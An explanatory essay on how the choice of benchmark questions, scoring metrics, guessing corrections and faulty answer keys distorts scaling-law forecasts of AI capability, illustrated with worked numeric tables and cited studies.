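# How the choice of benchmark questions and metrics distorts forecasts of AI capability

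## What is measured and what is extrapolated

A forecast of AI capability estimates how well a model will do at some kind of task before anyone has built or tested that model. Most such forecasts rest on benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A model's accuracy is the share of questions it answers correctly. The forecaster fits a curve to the scores of existing models and extends it to a larger model or a later date. Developers want these forecasts so that they can compare designs in small, cheap training runs before paying for a large one, and safety evaluators want to know at what size a model may gain a dangerous ability. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that the forecasts also matter to economists and governments, who have regulation and taxes to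 plan.

The Delphi models show how much a forecast can depend on the scoring. Delphi is a family of open language models that share one recipe and differ in size and in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The largest took 10²³ FLOP, about 30,000 times as many as the smallest. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that every Delphi model below 10²² FLOP gets between 0.5% and 2% of the questions right on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level maths word problems. Judged by those scores, more compute seems to bring little improvement, but the 10²³ FLOP model then scores 25.9%, which looks like a sudden gain.

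Other measurements of the same models show steady improvement, without a stall or a jump. Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the Delphi team's page for one of the smaller models, notes that accuracy stays near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP even while the underlying probabilities improve smoothly. When van Adrichem and colleagues showed each model a worked solution with a random half of the words blanked out, every model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP upward scored above 7%, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones.

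*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) plotted the performance of LaMDA models, an early Google family, on word unscrambling and similar tasks. Models trained with up to about 10²² FLOP failed nearly every question, but the probability they gave to the right answers was already rising with compute. Researchers still dispute whether "emergent" abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, are a product of the scoring. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the metric explains some reported cases but not others.

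### Scoring a single question

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. To produce an answer, the software samples a token at random according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If "Mercury" consists of two tokens, and the model gives the first 0.1 and the second 0.6, the word has probability 0.06. These products become tiny for long answers, so researchers usually take the logarithm, called the log-likelihood, which here is ln 0.06 = −2.81. Values closer to zero are better.

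A small model asked "Which planet is nearest the Sun?" might give the options Mercury, Venus, Earth and Mars probabilities of 0.06, 0.09, 0.03 and 0.02. The remaining 0.80 is on continuations that are not options, such as the start of a longer sentence. Schaeffer and colleagues describe how evaluators turn such probabilities into the usual scores. The evaluator first divides each option's probability by the options' total, 0.20, which gives shares of 0.30, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.10. The option with the largest share counts as the model's choice. Here that is Venus, so accuracy on this question is 0.

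The Brier score keeps more of the information. It sums the squared differences between the shares and the truth, which is 1 for Mercury and 0 for the rest. The small model's score is 0.70² + 0.45² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.725. A perfect answer scores 0 and an even spread over four options scores 0.75, so by this measure the small model is barely better than an even spread.

The pass rate is the probability that one sampled answer is correct. It is 0.30 if the software samples only from the four options, and 0.06 if the model writes freely and only "Mercury" counts as correct. On benchmarks without options, such as GSM8K, the model writes freely. The Delphi figures above are average pass rates. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimated them by sampling 64 answers per question from each trained copy of a model.

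Now imagine two larger models, each of which doubles the probability of the right word.

| Model | Mercury, Venus, Earth, Mars | Log-likelihood | Pass rate among the options | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.06, 0.09, 0.03, 0.02 | −2.81 | 0.30 | 0.725 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.12, 0.135, 0.03, 0.015 | −2.12 | 0.40 | 0.575 | 0 |
| Large | 0.24, 0.15, 0.06, 0.05 | −1.43 | 0.48 | 0.385 | 1 |

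The log-likelihood rises by the same 0.69 at each step. Accuracy stays at 0 until Mercury overtakes Venus as the model's top answer, then jumps to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the general case, in which an underlying score grows smoothly with model size *s*, say as *a* log *s* + *b*, but a pass-or-fail result based on a threshold for that score can change sharply.

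### Loss and scaling laws

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives higher probability to real text. Training loss measures progress as the average negative log-likelihood per token on text like the training data, so lower is better. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. For the largest Delphi model, with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, that comes to 9 × 10²², close to the stated 10²³.

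Loss falls with size and data in a remarkably regular way, and Kaplan and colleagues gave the regularity its name, scaling laws, in 2020. The most widely used formula, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports it, is

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β.

Here *e* is the loss that remains at any scale, and the other two terms are the loss added by having too few parameters and too little text. If α were 0.3, a tenfold increase in parameters would halve the first of these two terms. The forecaster estimates the five constants from small runs and then inserts the *N* and *D* of the large one. This can work very well for loss. Marin forecast the final loss of the largest Delphi run using 300 times less compute than the run, and published the forecast before the result was known. The forecast was within 0.2% of the actual loss.

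So the same family of models yielded an excellent forecast of loss and a flat, uninformative line of GSM8K scores. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and hardly anyone outside a training team cares about it for its own sake. People want to know whether the model can do the maths, and predicting that from loss is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance followed loss in a smooth, predictable way on only 18.

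### From a pool of questions to a forecast

Every benchmark forecast requires someone to select questions from a pool, score the answers, average the scores, fit a curve to the averages and read off a value for a model or date not yet seen. Each step involves a choice, often between several defensible options.

The selection of questions and models matters because questions do not all improve together. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) note in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* that a benchmark's accuracy combines many separate curves, one per question, so its trend depends heavily on the mix. A forecaster can drop questions, as OpenAI did with the hardest coding problems in its forecast for GPT-4, or drop models. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their main curve only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance,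 because they considered lower scores too noisy to help. This is reasonable, but it means the method cannot produce a forecast for a family of models until some of them have passed that threshold.

The same questions can produce quite different trends depending on how the answers are scored. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, tested 95 models on almost 89,000 multiple-choice questions. They prompted each model to pick an option, and they also turned every option into a plain statement and checked whether the true one had the lowest perplexity (the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, used so that length would not decide the result). Prompted accuracy rose steeply with model size. Accuracy on the statements rose slowly and levelled off well below the best prompted results, although small models often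 did better on the statements than when prompted. When the team scored the options by likelihood inside the original question, the trend again resembled prompting, so the use of probabilities does not in itself explain the difference. How the alternatives are presented seems to matter more.

Some scores also need rescaling before they can be compared. Guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, and faulty answer keys can make 100% unattainable. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, rescales each benchmark so that guessing scores 0 and the highest attainable score is 1. It treats 43% of the questions in the first three tiers of FrontierMath's original version as faulty, so a raw score of 40% there becomes about 70% (0.40/0.57). The correction is sensible, but it also changes the steepness of any curve fitted to the scores.

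Two models can rank in one order by average pass rate and in the opposite order by pass@50, which counts a question as solved if any of 50 attempts succeeds. Suppose one model always solves 2 questions out of 100 and never solves the others, while a second has a 1% chance on every question. The first has the higher average pass rate, 2% against 1%. But its pass@50 is still 2%, while the second model's is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The rankings of real models can also depend on the measure. Van Adrichem and colleagues ranked seven weak models on part of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark, by average pass rate and by pass@*k*. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means chance agreement, agreement between the two rankings was 0.62 with five attempts per question and 0.05 with fifty. Since two reasonable measures can rank weak models so differently, a curve through weak models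 probably has no single correct slope.

Forecasts also depend on details of the test set-up that few of their readers see. Lourie and colleagues compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores for one group's models went up and down as loss fell, while scores for the other's followed a clean curve. The groups used different model architectures, task formatting and numbers of answer options, and the comparison doesn't show which of these was responsible.

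### Larger models and later dates

The last link, extension, comes in two kinds. Compute-based forecasts predict what a model will be able to do at a given scale, such as whether one with 100 times the training compute will solve a particular task, while date-based forecasts predict when some system will reach a particular score.

Compute-based forecasts are the cleaner of the two, since a developer can train a series of models with one recipe and vary little besides scale. The results hold for that recipe but may not hold for others. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which Google's PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not, even though PaLM had used less training compute than either. Better data or a better architecture may explain the difference, but nobody has run the experiment that would separate the two explanations.

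Turning a forecast about scale into a date requires a second forecast of how fast scale will grow. Suppose a curve predicts the desired score at 100 times today's compute. If the compute used in the largest training runs quadruples every year, a model of that size is 3.3 years away. If it triples, the model is 4.2 years away. Most date-based forecasts skip this step and plot scores directly against release dates. The slope then combines the effects of more compute, better algorithms, better data and any tools the newer systems had during the test, and the forecaster has to assume that the combined effect will keep growing at its past rate.

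Public data make it difficult to separate the factors behind a trend in AI capability. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compiled data on 62 systems. Only seven had both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task (in skilled-human time) a system can complete half the time. Compute was missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including all those released in 2026, and none of the 35 systems with downloadable weights had a time horizon. Costa's sample does not cover every system, but adding a few more would not close the gap. Costa also lists what a score depends on besides the model: the version of the benchmark, the prompt or agent software, the computation allowed per answer, the judge that marks it and the date. Most of these will usually have changed during the period covered by a multi-year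 curve.

### Fit and prediction

A curve can fit every known point closely and still predict poorly beyond them. Fit error is the gap between the curve and the scores the forecaster used to draw it. Held-out error is the gap between the curve and scores the forecaster kept aside. For a forecast, these should be the scores of the largest or latest models, because the curve will be extended to models that are larger or later still.

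An extrapolated score can be far from the measured one. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard S-shaped curve to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a mathematics competition. The curve has two adjustable constants, so two points are enough to determine it. It predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score near 100%, but the model scored 12%.

The S-curve assumes that the log-odds of success, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise by an equal amount with each equal step in scale. Suppose two small models, one step apart, score 0.1% and 1%. Their log-odds are −6.9 and −4.6, a rise of 2.3, and four more such steps give a forecast of 99%. If the smaller model had scored 0.5% instead, the rise would be 0.7 and the forecast 14%. A difference of four correct answers per thousand questions, at the low scores where luck has the most influence, therefore changes the forecast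 from 99% to 14%. The curve fits the two points exactly in both cases.

Fitting more models helps because the formula can then fail to match the points. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a formula for accuracy in terms of model size and training data to a large set of their own runs, holding out those with the most compute or the most training text per parameter. The average error was 0.9 percentage points on the fitted runs and 1.8 on the held-out runs. A simpler formula that used only compute was tested on models up to 6.7 times larger than any in the fit. Its average error was 2.0 points across twelve benchmarks, though it was 5.6 on GSM8K. These results are good over this short range, but they give much less support to a forecast for a model 100 times larger, and none to a forecast for a model trained with a different recipe.

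Held-out tests are also weaker evidence when the forecaster already knows the answers. Anyone who tries ten formulas and reports the one that happened to match the largest model has in effect fitted the formula to that model too. A forecast published in advance, like Marin's for the Delphi loss, avoids this problem but is expensive to check because somebody has to train the large model.

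## The same progress plotted as accuracy, error and odds

The S-curve that predicted a Qwen2.5 model would score near 100% on AIME assumed that log-odds rise in equal steps. Assuming equal steps in accuracy, or equal percentage cuts in errors, would have given a different forecast from the same two scores. All three measures carry the same information about a single score, since the accuracy determines the error rate and the log-odds. But progress that looks steady on one scale appears to speed up or slow down on another, which is why the forecasts differ.

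### Why a percentage has to level off

A score confined between 0 and 1 can't keep rising by equal amounts. A model at 95% can gain at most five more points, so its gains have to shrink. Scores also have to flatten out somewhere above 0 as models get smaller. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* divides the resulting S-curve into three parts. Models much too weak for a benchmark do no better than guessing, models roughly matched to it gain in proportion to their ability, and models much too strong for it have almost nothing left to gain.

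A hypothetical family of models improves at a constant rate, with every tenfold increase in training compute raising the log-odds of a correct answer by exactly 1. Each tenfold increase therefore multiplies the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), by *e*, or about 2.72.

| Relative compute | Log-odds | Accuracy | Gain in points | Error rate | Errors left, as a share of the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
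| 1 | −4 | 1.8% | – | 98.2% | – |
| 10 | −3 | 4.7% | 2.9 | 95.3% | 97% |
| 10² | −2 | 11.9% | 7.2 | 88.1% | 92% |
| 10³ | −1 | 26.9% | 15.0 | 73.1% | 83% |
| 10⁴ | 0 | 50.0% | 23.1 | 50.0% | 68% |
| 10⁵ | 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 26.9% | 54% |
| 10⁶ | 2 | 88.1% | 15.0 | 11.9% | 44% |
| 10⁷ | 3 | 95.3% | 7.2 | 4.7% | 40% |
| 10⁸ | 4 | 98.2% | 2.9 | 1.8% | 38% |

Plotted as accuracy, the family's progress is slow, then fast, then slow again, because a small rise in log-odds at accuracy *p* raises accuracy by *p*(1 − *p*) times as much. That factor is 0.25 at 50% accuracy and only 0.018 at either end of the table, so the same small rise in log-odds increases accuracy about 14 times as much in the middle as at the ends.

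### Five ways to extend two points

Suppose a forecaster has seen only the first four models, with scores of 1.8, 4.7, 11.9 and 26.9%, and extends the trend between the last two. The forecast depends on what they expect to stay constant from one tenfold step to the next.

| What stays the same at each step | Forecast three steps on | Forecast five steps on |
|---|---|---|
| Points gained (raw accuracy, or raw error) | 72% | 102% |
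| Growth factor of accuracy (exponential) | 309% | far above 100% |
| Share of errors removed (log error) | 58% | 71% |
| Factor by which −ln(accuracy) shrinks | 73% | 89% |
| Growth factor of the odds (log-odds) | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| *Actual score* | *88.1%* | *98.2%* |

The exponential forecast passes 100% at the second step, where it gives 137%. The newsletter post *Large language models are not improving exponentially* discusses a real example, the writer Ethan Mollick's plot of scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The plot's dashed exponential curve climbs to 100% and then abruptly goes flat. An exponential can fit the bottom of an S-curve quite well, because accuracy and odds are nearly equal when both are small, but it can't predict where the curve will bend.

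Log error has the opposite weakness. The step from 11.9% to 26.9% accuracy removes only 17% of the errors, so a forecaster who expects every later step to remove 17% will greatly underestimate later accuracy. When accuracy is high, assuming that each step removes a constant share of errors works well. Log-odds equal ln(*p*) − ln(1 − *p*), and the first term is almost zero at high accuracy, so log-odds rise by about as much as the logarithm of the error rate falls.

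To someone who sees only the top of the table, scores of 88.1, 95.3 and 98.2% look like a plateau, but the error rate more than halves at each step, from 11.9% to 4.7% to 1.8%. *More on progress in image recognition* (2017) replotted the best scores on ImageNet, a standard test of image classification, as the negative logarithm of the error rate, and the result looked like a straight line over time. Some plateaus remain on all of these scales, though. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* gives the best ImageNet accuracy as 91% in 2021 and only 0.1 percentage points higher in 2022, which reduced errors by about 1%.

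Log-odds does well in the table of forecasts because the example was built to follow it, but real models may not follow it. The fourth rule in the table underlies the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to their own runs, −ln(*Q*) = *A*/*C*^α, where *Q* is accuracy and *C* is compute. It also produces an S-curve that stays between 0 and 1 and passes exactly through 11.9% and 26.9%, but three steps later it is 15 percentage points below the log-odds forecast. Extended back to smaller models, Krajewski's formula gives 3.2% and 0.4% where the example has 4.7% and 1.8%. On a benchmark of 200 questions, that means about 6 correct answers instead of 9, and 1 instead of 4, differences that luck could easily explain.

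Theory doesn't settle the choice either. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) derives a curve of Krajewski's shape by assuming that an answer needs *T* correct tokens and that the loss per token, *L*, falls as a power of compute. Accuracy is then *e*^(−*LT*). When accuracy is close to 1, the error rate is roughly *LT*, so its logarithm falls linearly with log compute. The paper also cites evidence from large collections of benchmarks for an ordinary S-curve, in which underlying ability rises linearly with log compute.

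Log-odds are also symmetric around 50%, so a forecast based on them implies that going from 2% to 5% takes as much compute as going from 95% to 98%. There is no obvious reason for this to hold when questions vary in difficulty. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), which relates compute to scores on the multi-subject exam MMLU-Pro, repeats its main analysis with an asymmetric version of log-odds as a check.

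### Noise at the two ends

Log-odds magnify differences near 0% and 100% accuracy, including those due to luck. On 200 questions, a model with 3 errors has log-odds of 4.18 and a model with 5 errors has 3.66. In the example family, that two-question gap corresponds to 3.3 times the compute. Near 50% accuracy, two extra correct answers raise log-odds by only 0.04. If a forecaster fits a line to log-odds without giving the extreme points less weight, the noisiest scores will strongly influence the fit.

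*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) uses Akhtar and colleagues' definition of a saturated benchmark as one whose leading models are statistically indistinguishable. In the simplest version of their formula, the standard error of the difference between two scores, *s*₁ and *s*₂, is the square root of [*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₂(1 − *s*₂)]/*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. For scores of 95.3% and 98.2% on 200 questions, the standard error is 1.8 points. The gap of 2.9 points is only 1.7 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about two, although the better model has 2.7 times the odds and 62% fewer errors. With 1,000 questions, the gap would be 3.7 standard errors. A benchmark can therefore stop separating models while they are still improving quickly. Rescaling the scores cannot restore the lost information, but adding questions or using harder ones would.

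A perfect score is a bigger problem, because its log-odds are infinite. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), which predicts missing benchmark scores from known ones, compares six ways of rescaling the scores. It moves scores of 0% and 100% slightly inward before taking log-odds. The size of this adjustment is arbitrary, but it affects the result. If the analyst replaces 100% with 99.5%, the log-odds are 5.3, and with 99.99% they are 9.2. In the example family, that difference equals the gain from almost four tenfold increases in compute.

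### Correcting for guesses

Guessing raises the floor. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, with a chance *c* of being right each time. Its accuracy is *Q* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*c*, and solving for *k* gives the standard correction:

*k* = (*Q* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

A score of 62.5% on a four-option test becomes 50%, and a score of 25% becomes 0.

Skipping the correction for guessing can ruin an otherwise sound forecast. If the example family took a four-option test and guessed whenever it didn't know, its third and fourth models would score 33.9% and 45.2% instead of 11.9% and 26.9%. A forecaster who converts those raw scores to log-odds and extends the line by three steps gets 77%, while the actual score would be 91%. The raw scores are close to their floor of 25%, where the curve is flat, but the log-odds formula assumes a floor of 0, so the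 extended line rises too slowly. *Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) avoids the error by using ln((*Q* − *c*)/(1 − *Q*)), which is the log-odds of the corrected score *k*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) builds the same floor into the S-curves it fits to 19 groups of reasoning questions.

A benchmark's chance level can differ from the accuracy expected from blind guessing. Krajewski and colleagues measured the chance level for several benchmarks by training ten tiny models with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP each and averaging their scores. The tiny models got 29.1% on the school science test ARC-Easy and 21.5% on its harder companion ARC-Challenge, although a blind guess among four options would give 25% on both. Presumably even a tiny model assigns higher probability to some wordings than to others, which happens to favour the right answers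 on ARC-Easy and the wrong ones on ARC-Challenge.

The four-point difference between the textbook and measured chance levels on ARC-Easy has a large effect at low scores. A score of 30% corrects to 6.7% with the textbook level of 25%, and to 1.3% with the measured one. The corrected scores differ by 1.7 in log-odds, which corresponds to a factor of about 50 in compute in the example family. At a score of 80% the choice hardly matters, since the corrected values are 73% and 72%. On ARC-Challenge, a score of 24% is slightly negative after the textbook correction, so it has no log-odds, while the measured chance level corrects it to a usable 3.2%.

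More fundamentally, the correction doesn't account for partial knowledge, since it treats every answer as either known or guessed blindly. A model that always ruled out two of the four options and then picked at random would score 50%. The correction would credit it with knowing a third of the answers, although it knows none of them outright and has learned something about all of them.

### What wrong answer keys do to the top

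Faulty questions lower the highest accuracy a model can reach. If 5% of a benchmark's answer keys are wrong and every model loses those marks, a model that fails a share *e* of the remaining questions shows an error rate of 0.05 + 0.95*e*.

| True error rate | Visible error rate | Visible cut from the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | – |
| 10% | 14.5% | 40% |
| 5% | 9.75% | 33% |
| 2.5% | 7.4% | 24% |

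The benchmark shows a slowdown even though the model halves its errors at each step. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't correct this, because log-odds are calculated as if the maximum score were 100%, when it is actually 95%. In the example model family, the last tenfold increase in compute would raise the measured log-odds by 0.38 instead of 1.

If 5% of the keys are known to be bad, subtracting 5 points from the visible error rate and dividing the result by 0.95 gives the true error rate. This correction requires knowing the share of bad keys quite accurately. From the 7.4% in the last row, someone who put the share at 4% would estimate a true error rate of 3.5%, while someone who put it at 6% would estimate 1.5%.

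Real benchmarks contain enough faults for this to matter. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, rechecked samples from fifteen popular ones. They gave every question to several leading models and inspected by hand each question that at least one model got wrong. This finds only some of the faults, since it misses an ambiguous question if every model happens to read it as its author did. In most of the fifteen benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent failures came from faulty questions. Even so, on most of the cleaned benchmarks, no model tested in January 2025 got everything right. Benchmarks are usually retired when models reach 90 to 95%, on the assumption that the remaining errors are noise, and this hides real errors too. Vendrow and colleagues reported error counts instead of accuracy because they expected accuracies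 in the high 90s on many of the benchmarks.

The paper's text puts the faulty share of GSM8K at 5%, but its table of 300 rechecked questions lists 26 removed and one relabelled, which is 9%. Leading models were scoring about 95% on GSM8K at the time. If 9% is typical of the whole benchmark, those models must have given the expected answer to at least four in nine of the faulty questions. So it is too simple to assume that models always lose a mark on a faulty question, and the real maximum score is unclear.

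Wrong answer keys can even raise a model's score. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined reward models, which grade other models' answers during training. One leading reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels that the audit detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. A likely reason is that it had seen the benchmark's answers in training, or that its developers had tuned it too closely to the benchmark. On a test with 5% wrong keys, a difference that large would add two points of accuracy, almost as much as the last halving of errors in the table above. According to the audit, benchmark builders also copy questions from older benchmarks with their errors intact, so the same errors can create a false ceiling in several trends.

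Krajewski and colleagues tried to estimate the ceiling from the curve itself by adding a constant to their formula. For seven of twelve benchmarks, the fitted ceiling stayed at 100%. For three it was between 90% and 95%, and on one of these, the everyday physics test PIQA, the average prediction error for held-out larger models fell from 1.5 percentage points to 0.2. But the fit also put the ceiling at 78% for WinoGrande, a test of pronouns, and at 51% for the question set WebQS, and the team considers both figures unlikely to be correct. The models used for those fits were still far from a perfect score, and in that range a curve that will level off at 78% looks much like one that won't. Checking a random sample of questions by hand is slower, but it doesn't depend on the shape of the curve. It also finds faults wherever they are, which matters because they tend to be concentrated among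 the questions that models fail. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), between 42% and 48% of the errors of the five most accurate vision models were on images with suspect labels.

### A change of metric that reversed the trend

Unlike the rescalings so far, a different scoring rule can change which of two models is ahead. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested language models as forecasters and found that the more capable ones scored better under one rule and worse under another.

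Their 29 models read reports from simulated games of Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight, and forecast what would happen later in the same game. Each question came in two forms. The binary form asked, for example, whether the Romans' treasury would be larger at turn 180 than at turn 60, and its score was the squared gap between the model's probability and the outcome. The continuous form asked how large the treasury would be. The model answered with five percentiles, from the 10th to the 90th, and the team scored the whole distribution with the continuous ranked probability score:

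CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*z* ≥ *y*])² d*z*.

*F*(*z*) is the probability the model gives to a value of at most *z*, *y* is the actual value, and the bracket is 1 when *z* ≥ *y* and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula adds up the binary score over every possible threshold. Lower scores are better, and there is no upper limit.

The team compared forecast quality with each model's place on Epoch AI's index, using a rank correlation ρ that is positive when more capable models forecast better. For the binary questions, ρ was +0.45. For the continuous questions, it was +0.67 at the shortest of seven horizons and −0.42 at the longest. To rule out the question format as the cause, Merrill and colleagues converted the continuous forecasts into binary ones, using the probability each forecast gave to exceeding the typical outcome. For the four quantities that often decline in the game, such as treasury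 and territory, ρ was +0.50 for the converted forecasts and −0.51 for the original ones, even though both came from the same model outputs.

In an invented example, two models both give a 30% chance that a treasury will exceed 100 coins, but one puts its 90th percentile at 200 coins and the other at 2,000. A war breaks out and the treasury ends at 50. Both models get a binary score of 0.09, but CRPS penalizes the second more heavily because its upper estimate is 1,950 coins too high, compared with 150 for the first. The more capable models in the study behaved like the second one. They raised their upper estimates to follow growth but hardly moved their lower estimates, so they overshot badly when the growth ended.

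At the longest horizon, the models' 90th percentile estimates for those four quantities were too low too often. Outcomes fell below them only 61% of the time on average, instead of 90%, and the more capable models came closer to 90%. Those models scored worse on CRPS because their misses were larger, which doesn't mean that they understood the risks less well. Whether it makes them worse forecasters depends on how much a large overshoot would harm the user.

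The evidence for the reversal in the game is moderate, as the 95% interval for the −0.42 runs from −0.72 to −0.02. For the four quantities that often decline, the correlation at the longest horizon is −0.50, but leaving out the treasury questions weakens it to −0.26, which chance could explain. Models high on the index also differ from the others in age, developer and training, though in a smaller experiment within the Llama 3.1 family, size and instruction training each made long-range forecasts of simulated epidemics worse. The pattern reappeared in American measles data from all 35 seasons between 1928 and 1962, but not in influenza data. It also seems to occur only when growth accelerates before it breaks, because the more capable models did better (+0.61) on series with steady linear growth and the same kind of crash. The study's other real-world cases, including COVID-19 and the American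 housing bubble, can't show how often such failures occur, since the team picked them knowing that a reversal had taken place.

### Which scale for which purpose

Someone who asks a model a single question cares about accuracy, and would see a rise from 95.3% to 98.2% as a small improvement. A company that processes a million documents a day would see its daily errors drop from about 47,000 to 18,000, and could perhaps do without more than half of the people who correct them. Reliability engineers would naturally measure the error rate, and would plot its logarithm to see how many more times it has to halve.

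The choice of metric also changes comparisons between developers. If one company in the example always has ten times the compute of another, its lead is 23 points when the two score 50% and 27%, but 3 points when they score 98% and 95%. In log-odds, the lead stays the same. A policymaker who looked only at accuracy might conclude that compute had stopped mattering. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* treats the choice of metric as the central question about small developers: they catch up if near-perfect performance on a fixed task is all anyone wants, but stay behind if what matters is an ability with no upper limit.

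The useful scale for extrapolation is the one on which held-out models fall on a straight line, after correcting for guessing and wrong answer keys. Log-odds are a sensible first candidate for scores that run from near the floor to near the ceiling, and log error is a sensible first candidate for scores that are already high. When the available scores fit two scales about equally well, as with the forecasts of 73% and 88% above, the forecast should be the whole range between the two results.

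The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* recommends giving up the search for a scale and instead tracking milestones and comparing sample outputs side by side. Samples can reveal changes that no score picks up, but a milestone is a pass-or-fail threshold on some underlying ability. If the milestone were 90% accuracy, the example family would show no progress during its first six tenfold increases in compute, and would pass soon after.

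## Why multiple-choice accuracy is harder to predict than log-likelihood

Marking multiple-choice answers right or wrong discards a lot of information, and rescaling the final score, for example to log-odds, can't restore it. As training compute increases, the log-likelihood of a correct option usually rises steadily, while the mark for the same question can stay at 0, jump to 1 or fall back again. In a 2024 paper, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the incorrect answer options cause this difference.

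### From log-likelihood to right or wrong

As with the earlier question about the planet nearest the Sun, the evaluator goes from the correct option's log-likelihood, ln *p*, to its probability *p*, and then to its share among the listed options,

*s* = *p*/(*p* + *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃),

where *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ are the probabilities of the wrong options. The last step is the mark, 1 or 0. The wrong options play no part in ln *p* or *p*, but they affect both the share and the mark.

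In an invented example, a larger model improves on the correct option and still loses the mark.

| | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct option | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.01, 0.01, 0.005 | 0.05, 0.01, 0.01 |
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | −3.91 | −3.22 |
| Share of the correct option | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.63 |
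| Accuracy | 1 | 0 |

The larger model gives the correct option twice as much probability as the smaller model does, but it gives one of the wrong options five times as much. This can happen during learning because a model that has learned that the answer to a question is a metal will raise the probability of every metal among the options, and for a while a wrong one may gain more than the right one.

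If the correct option's share of the probability is above one half, the model gets the question right, because no other option can have a larger share. With four options, a share below one quarter means the model gets it wrong, because some other option must then have more than a quarter. Between one quarter and one half, the result also depends on how the rest is divided among the wrong options. For example, a model that gives the correct option 0.4 gets the question right if the wrong options have 0.2 each, but not if one of them has the remaining 0.6.

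### How much predictability each step costs

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how much predictability was lost at each step, using five families of open models (Pythia, Cerebras-GPT, OLMo, INCITE and LLM360) and twelve benchmarks. Some series consisted of models of different sizes, and others of checkpoints, which are copies of a single model saved at different points in training. For each question, they calculated the correlation between training compute and the model's score across a series. A correlation near 1 means that scores on that question rose reliably with compute.

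On ARC-Challenge, the harder of the two school science tests, the results were similar for all the families.

| Score | Questions with a correlation above 0.75 |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood of the correct option | about 90% |
| Its probability | the same, if the correlation uses ranks |
| Its share among the options | about 40% |
| Brier score | little or no change from the share |
| Accuracy | fewer still |

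This order held across the benchmarks in at least 82.4% of comparisons using Pearson's correlation coefficient, 85.6% using Spearman's and 90.4% using Kendall's. The Brier score changes gradually but still depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. Its poor result matters because some of the same researchers had argued in 2023 that gradual scores make many sudden gains disappear.

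Part of the final drop, from share to accuracy, occurs because accuracy on a single question can only be 0 or 1, which creates ties between models. Suppose that, of eight models with increasing compute, only the largest gets a question right. Accuracy never falls as compute increases, but Spearman's correlation is only 0.58 because the other seven models are tied at 0. If the four largest get it right, the correlation is 0.87. Ties don't explain the drop from 90% to 40%, since shares can take any value between 0 and 1, so that drop is better evidence that the wrong options make performance harder to predict.

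The team calculated these correlations over whole series, including the largest models, and did not test predictions on held-out models, so the correlations are not forecasts.

### Why the wrong options don't cancel out

As a model changes, the probability it gives to wrong options may rise on some questions and fall on others. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the effects of these shifts on accuracy don't cancel out, even when averaged over a benchmark's hundreds or thousands of questions, because a shift affects accuracy only if it changes which option is most probable.

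A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly when the log-likelihood of the correct option is higher than that of the most likely wrong option. If the gaps between the two are normally distributed across a benchmark, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, accuracy is 84%. If the wrong options' probabilities vary more, so that the standard deviation is 2, accuracy drops to 69%, although the mean gap is the same. A forecaster therefore needs to know the spread of the gaps as well as their average.

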